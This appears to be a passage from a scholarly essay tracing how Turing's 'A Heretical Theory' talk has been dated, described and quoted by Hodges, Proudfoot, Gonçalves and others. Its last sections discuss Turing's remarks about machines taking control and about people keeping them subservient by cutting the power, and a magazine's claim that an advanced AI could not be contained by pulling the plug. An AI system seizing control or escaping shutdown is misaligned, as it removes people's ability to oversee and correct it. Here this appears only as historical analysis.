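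On The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges calls the talk a 1951 lecture, without the "circa". He gives no evidence for the year, but he tells readers they can see the typescript in the Turing Archive, so he probably took both the year and the word "lecture" from the description there. If so, he adds no independent support for either. On the same page he answers a question about recordings of Turing's broadcasts and mentions only the scripts of the May 1951 talk and the January 1952 discussion, so he evidently did not think of the heretical talk as a third broadcast.

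Elsewhere Hodges tends to leave out the heretical talk. His entry on Turing in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists the BBC talk of May 1951 among Turing's works but not the heretical talk, although Copeland prints the two in consecutive chapters. Similarly, when Hodges (2008) asks in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* whether Turing's ideas about machine intelligence developed after 1950, he turns to the BBC talk.

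This probably reflects Hodges's interests rather than any doubt about the heretical talk. In the May broadcast, Turing concedes that quantum mechanics might make the brain's behaviour impossible to predict, even in theory, which would undermine his claim that a computer could imitate the brain. Hodges thinks this concession, which is absent from the heretical talk, may mark the start of a new line of research for Turing.

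In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes that Turing recorded two talks for the BBC's Third Programme, one in May 1951 and the other in January 1952. She calls the May talk his first broadcast and says the BBC "then" asked him to make a second, meaning the January discussion. Her count of two covers only the Third Programme, which leaves room for another broadcast on the Home Service, but by her account any BBC broadcast of the heretical talk came after January 1952.

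Her count deserves some weight because she had studied Turing's radio scripts and drew on BBC records. She quotes an exchange about Turing between two BBC men, Archibald Clow and Christopher Holme. Clow, a producer, had met Turing in Manchester in 1950 and doubted he would make a good speaker. Holme replied that Turing should have every chance to develop his argument, "even if it requires more than one talk". She also reports that the BBC paid Turing 20 guineas for the January discussion, plus his train fare and hotel.

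If Proudfoot found the fee in a file on Turing as a contributor, she might have expected a payment for The '51 Society to be there too. But the fee could equally have come from the file on the January discussion. Holme seems to have had the Third Programme in mind, so his letters might not mention a programme that another part of the BBC made in Manchester. Proudfoot calls Copeland her colleague and recommends his work, so she probably knew that he considered the heretical talk a broadcast. She doesn't explain why she left it out.

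### Three descriptions by one author

Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at São Paulo and Cambridge, has described the talk in at least three works, not always in the same way. His doctoral thesis, *Machines will think* (2020), calls it a "BBC radio lecture". His 2023 article on Turing's irony counts it as one of two BBC broadcasts that Turing made in 1951. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) calls it a lecture to the "51 Society" and doesn't mention the BBC in connection with it.

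| Work by Gonçalves | The heretical talk | Source he cites for it | First broadcast of the 1952 discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 thesis | BBC radio lecture, c. 1951 | *The Essential Turing* | 14 January |
| 2023 article | BBC broadcast, 1951 | *The Essential Turing* | 15 January |
| 2024 article | Lecture to the "51 Society", c. 1951 | Typescript in AMT/B/4 | 14 January |

Gonçalves gives no reason for changing the venue from a broadcast in his 2023 article to a lecture in his 2024 article, and he may not have meant it as a correction. In 2024 he cites the typescript at King's instead of Copeland's book, and his description is almost word for word the catalogue's. He seems to have taken the venue from whichever source he was citing, so neither article is separate evidence of whether the talk was broadcast.

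Gonçalves also uses "circa" inconsistently. In his thesis he keeps it in the section heading, but then writes that, according to Copeland, Turing gave the lecture "at some point in the year of 1951", which is more definite than what Copeland says. In the 2023 article he gives plain 1951 in the sentence and "c." in the citation. In 2024 he writes "In 1951, he warned" and puts the "c." in a note, so anyone who copies either sentence without its citation or note will pass on an exact year.

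The thesis has other signs that Gonçalves was following Copeland closely. He repeats Copeland's mistake of calling the May broadcast the second in its series. He also places the heretical talk before the May broadcast in his chronology, and describes Turing as making one point "once more" in May. Copeland offers no evidence that the heretical talk came first, but he prints it as chapter 12 and the May broadcast as chapter 13, and a reader could easily mistake the order of the chapters for the order of events.

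Gonçalves writes that Copeland first published the text in 1999, but Copeland's note says that Sara Turing had printed it forty years earlier.

The date of 15 January for the 1952 discussion is almost certainly a slip, since Gonçalves gives the 14th both before and after it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the programme began at 9.35 p.m. and lasted nearly 45 minutes, so it didn't run into the 15th. Perhaps Gonçalves confused the date with 15 May, when Turing's earlier broadcast aired. The mistake does little harm because anyone can check the date against the BBC's listing. There is no listing or dated script that anyone could use to correct a similar slip about the heretical talk.

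### Where 1952 may have come from

Copeland, Hodges, Proudfoot and Gonçalves offer no evidence that Turing gave the heretical talk in 1952, although the year is possible because the programme was still running then.

The most likely explanation is that someone confused the talk with the discussion of January 1952. Proudfoot and Gonçalves both write of two broadcasts, but they mean different pairs. Proudfoot's second broadcast is the January discussion, while Gonçalves, who counts only 1951, means the heretical talk. A reader who combined the two accounts could easily conclude that the heretical talk was the broadcast of January 1952. Writers could have made the same mistake from 2004, when Copeland called the talk a broadcast, because they already knew of one broadcast in 1951 and another in 1952.

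If a source gives 1952, its other details should help show whether this is what happened. If the writer also mentions January, the Third Programme, or Jefferson and Braithwaite, the date almost certainly belongs to the discussion. A source that combines 1952 with the Home Service or The '51 Society would be much more interesting, because those details could not all have come from the discussion.

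In his 2023 article, Gonçalves writes that the January 1952 discussion "marked the end of Turing's public defense" of intelligent machines in the media. That claim is wrong if Turing gave the heretical talk, his most provocative statement about machines, on the radio later in 1952 or in 1953.

### Lines from two different talks

Two of Turing's best-known remarks about powerful machines come from different occasions. He spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments" in his May 1951 broadcast, and of machines taking control in "A Heretical Theory".

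In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot at first distinguishes the two talks, quoting one passage from Turing's "first BBC radio talk" and another from "another talk". But in the next paragraph she combines the May broadcast's "next millennium" with the heretical talk's line about control. A reader would naturally think that Turing expected machines to take control within a thousand years, but he gives no such period in the heretical talk.

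Proudfoot also changes the sense of the remark about the power supply. Turing says that "even if we could" keep the machines subservient in this way, people would still feel humbled as a species. He is granting the point for the sake of argument, but she has him joking that we might be able to do it. Next to the line about control, her version makes Turing seem to suggest a safeguard and then predict that it will fail, which he does not do in either talk.

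Proudfoot rearranges an earlier exchange too. She quotes Turing's prediction in *The Times* that machines would compete with the human intellect, describes the alarm it caused in the press, and then introduces his remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us with "But Turing said drily". The remark comes from the broadcast of May 1951, nearly two years after *The Times* printed the prediction in June 1949, but her wording makes it read like a reply to the newspapers.

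A writer for Information Age, a technology magazine, avoids this kind of merging. The article says Turing spoke the line about control "at a talk in 1951", without naming a venue, and attributes the next quotation to the 1950 paper. It slightly misquotes that paper, printing "We can see only" where Turing wrote "We can only see a short distance ahead", and dropping the word "there" from the rest of the sentence.

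The larger change is to the first quotation, which stops at "take control". Turing's sentence goes on to refer to *Erewhon*, and a few lines earlier he says he is assuming "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible. Without that reference and assumption, the line reads as an unconditional forecast. In Information Age it immediately follows a warning that nobody will be able to contain an advanced AI by pulling the plug, so it reads as an early version of the same warning.

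### How seriously did he mean it?

Whether that is a fair use of the line depends on how serious Turing was. Proudfoot thinks Turing was making fun of people who feared the machines, but with "a serious edge" to the humour, since he seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race. Gonçalves thinks "gentle mockery" is too mild a description. He calls the ending satire, meaning irony with a point, and thinks Turing aimed it at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power.

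His best evidence is that Turing had made similar remarks before. In his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing lists two objections that he calls "purely emotional". One is that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and intellectuals have more to lose than others. The other is a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". Both objections appear again in the 1950 paper and at the end of the heretical talk.

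This is good evidence that Turing seriously believed machines could rival people and that he enjoyed teasing intellectuals about it. It is weaker evidence that he expected machines to take control. In the 1950 paper, he comes closest to that prediction when he mentions man losing "his commanding position", but there he is describing a fear that he attributes to other people. Gonçalves also quotes Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge and recalled that with him "jest and earnest were often closely intermingled". It seems better to read the line as partly joking and partly serious than as simply a joke or a forecast.

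Gonçalves is less fair to Copeland. He suggests that Copeland read the vision as "childish comedy" when he called it "comic-strip stuff". But Gonçalves stops quoting just before the sentence praising Turing's foresight. Copeland also calls the vision "now hackneyed", so part of his complaint is about how familiar it had become by 2004.

The reference to Butler does not show whether Turing was joking. Proudfoot takes Butler to be ridiculing opponents of the machine age, which would make the mention of *Erewhon* part of the joke. Gonçalves also regards Butler as a satirist, but he thinks Turing took from the novel the serious idea that machines resemble a species and could evolve past us.

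The venue has some bearing on this dispute. Hodges wrote in his biography that the English sense of humour "muted" Turing's rebellious side, and Gonçalves answers that Turing's strong views appeared in some of Britain's most prominent media. His remarks in *The Times* and the May broadcast did, but the line about control may have reached only listeners in the north of England, or only the people in the room. If Copeland is right about the panel, those people included Newman or Polanyi, or others like them, and Turing was teasing intellectuals about their jobs in person.
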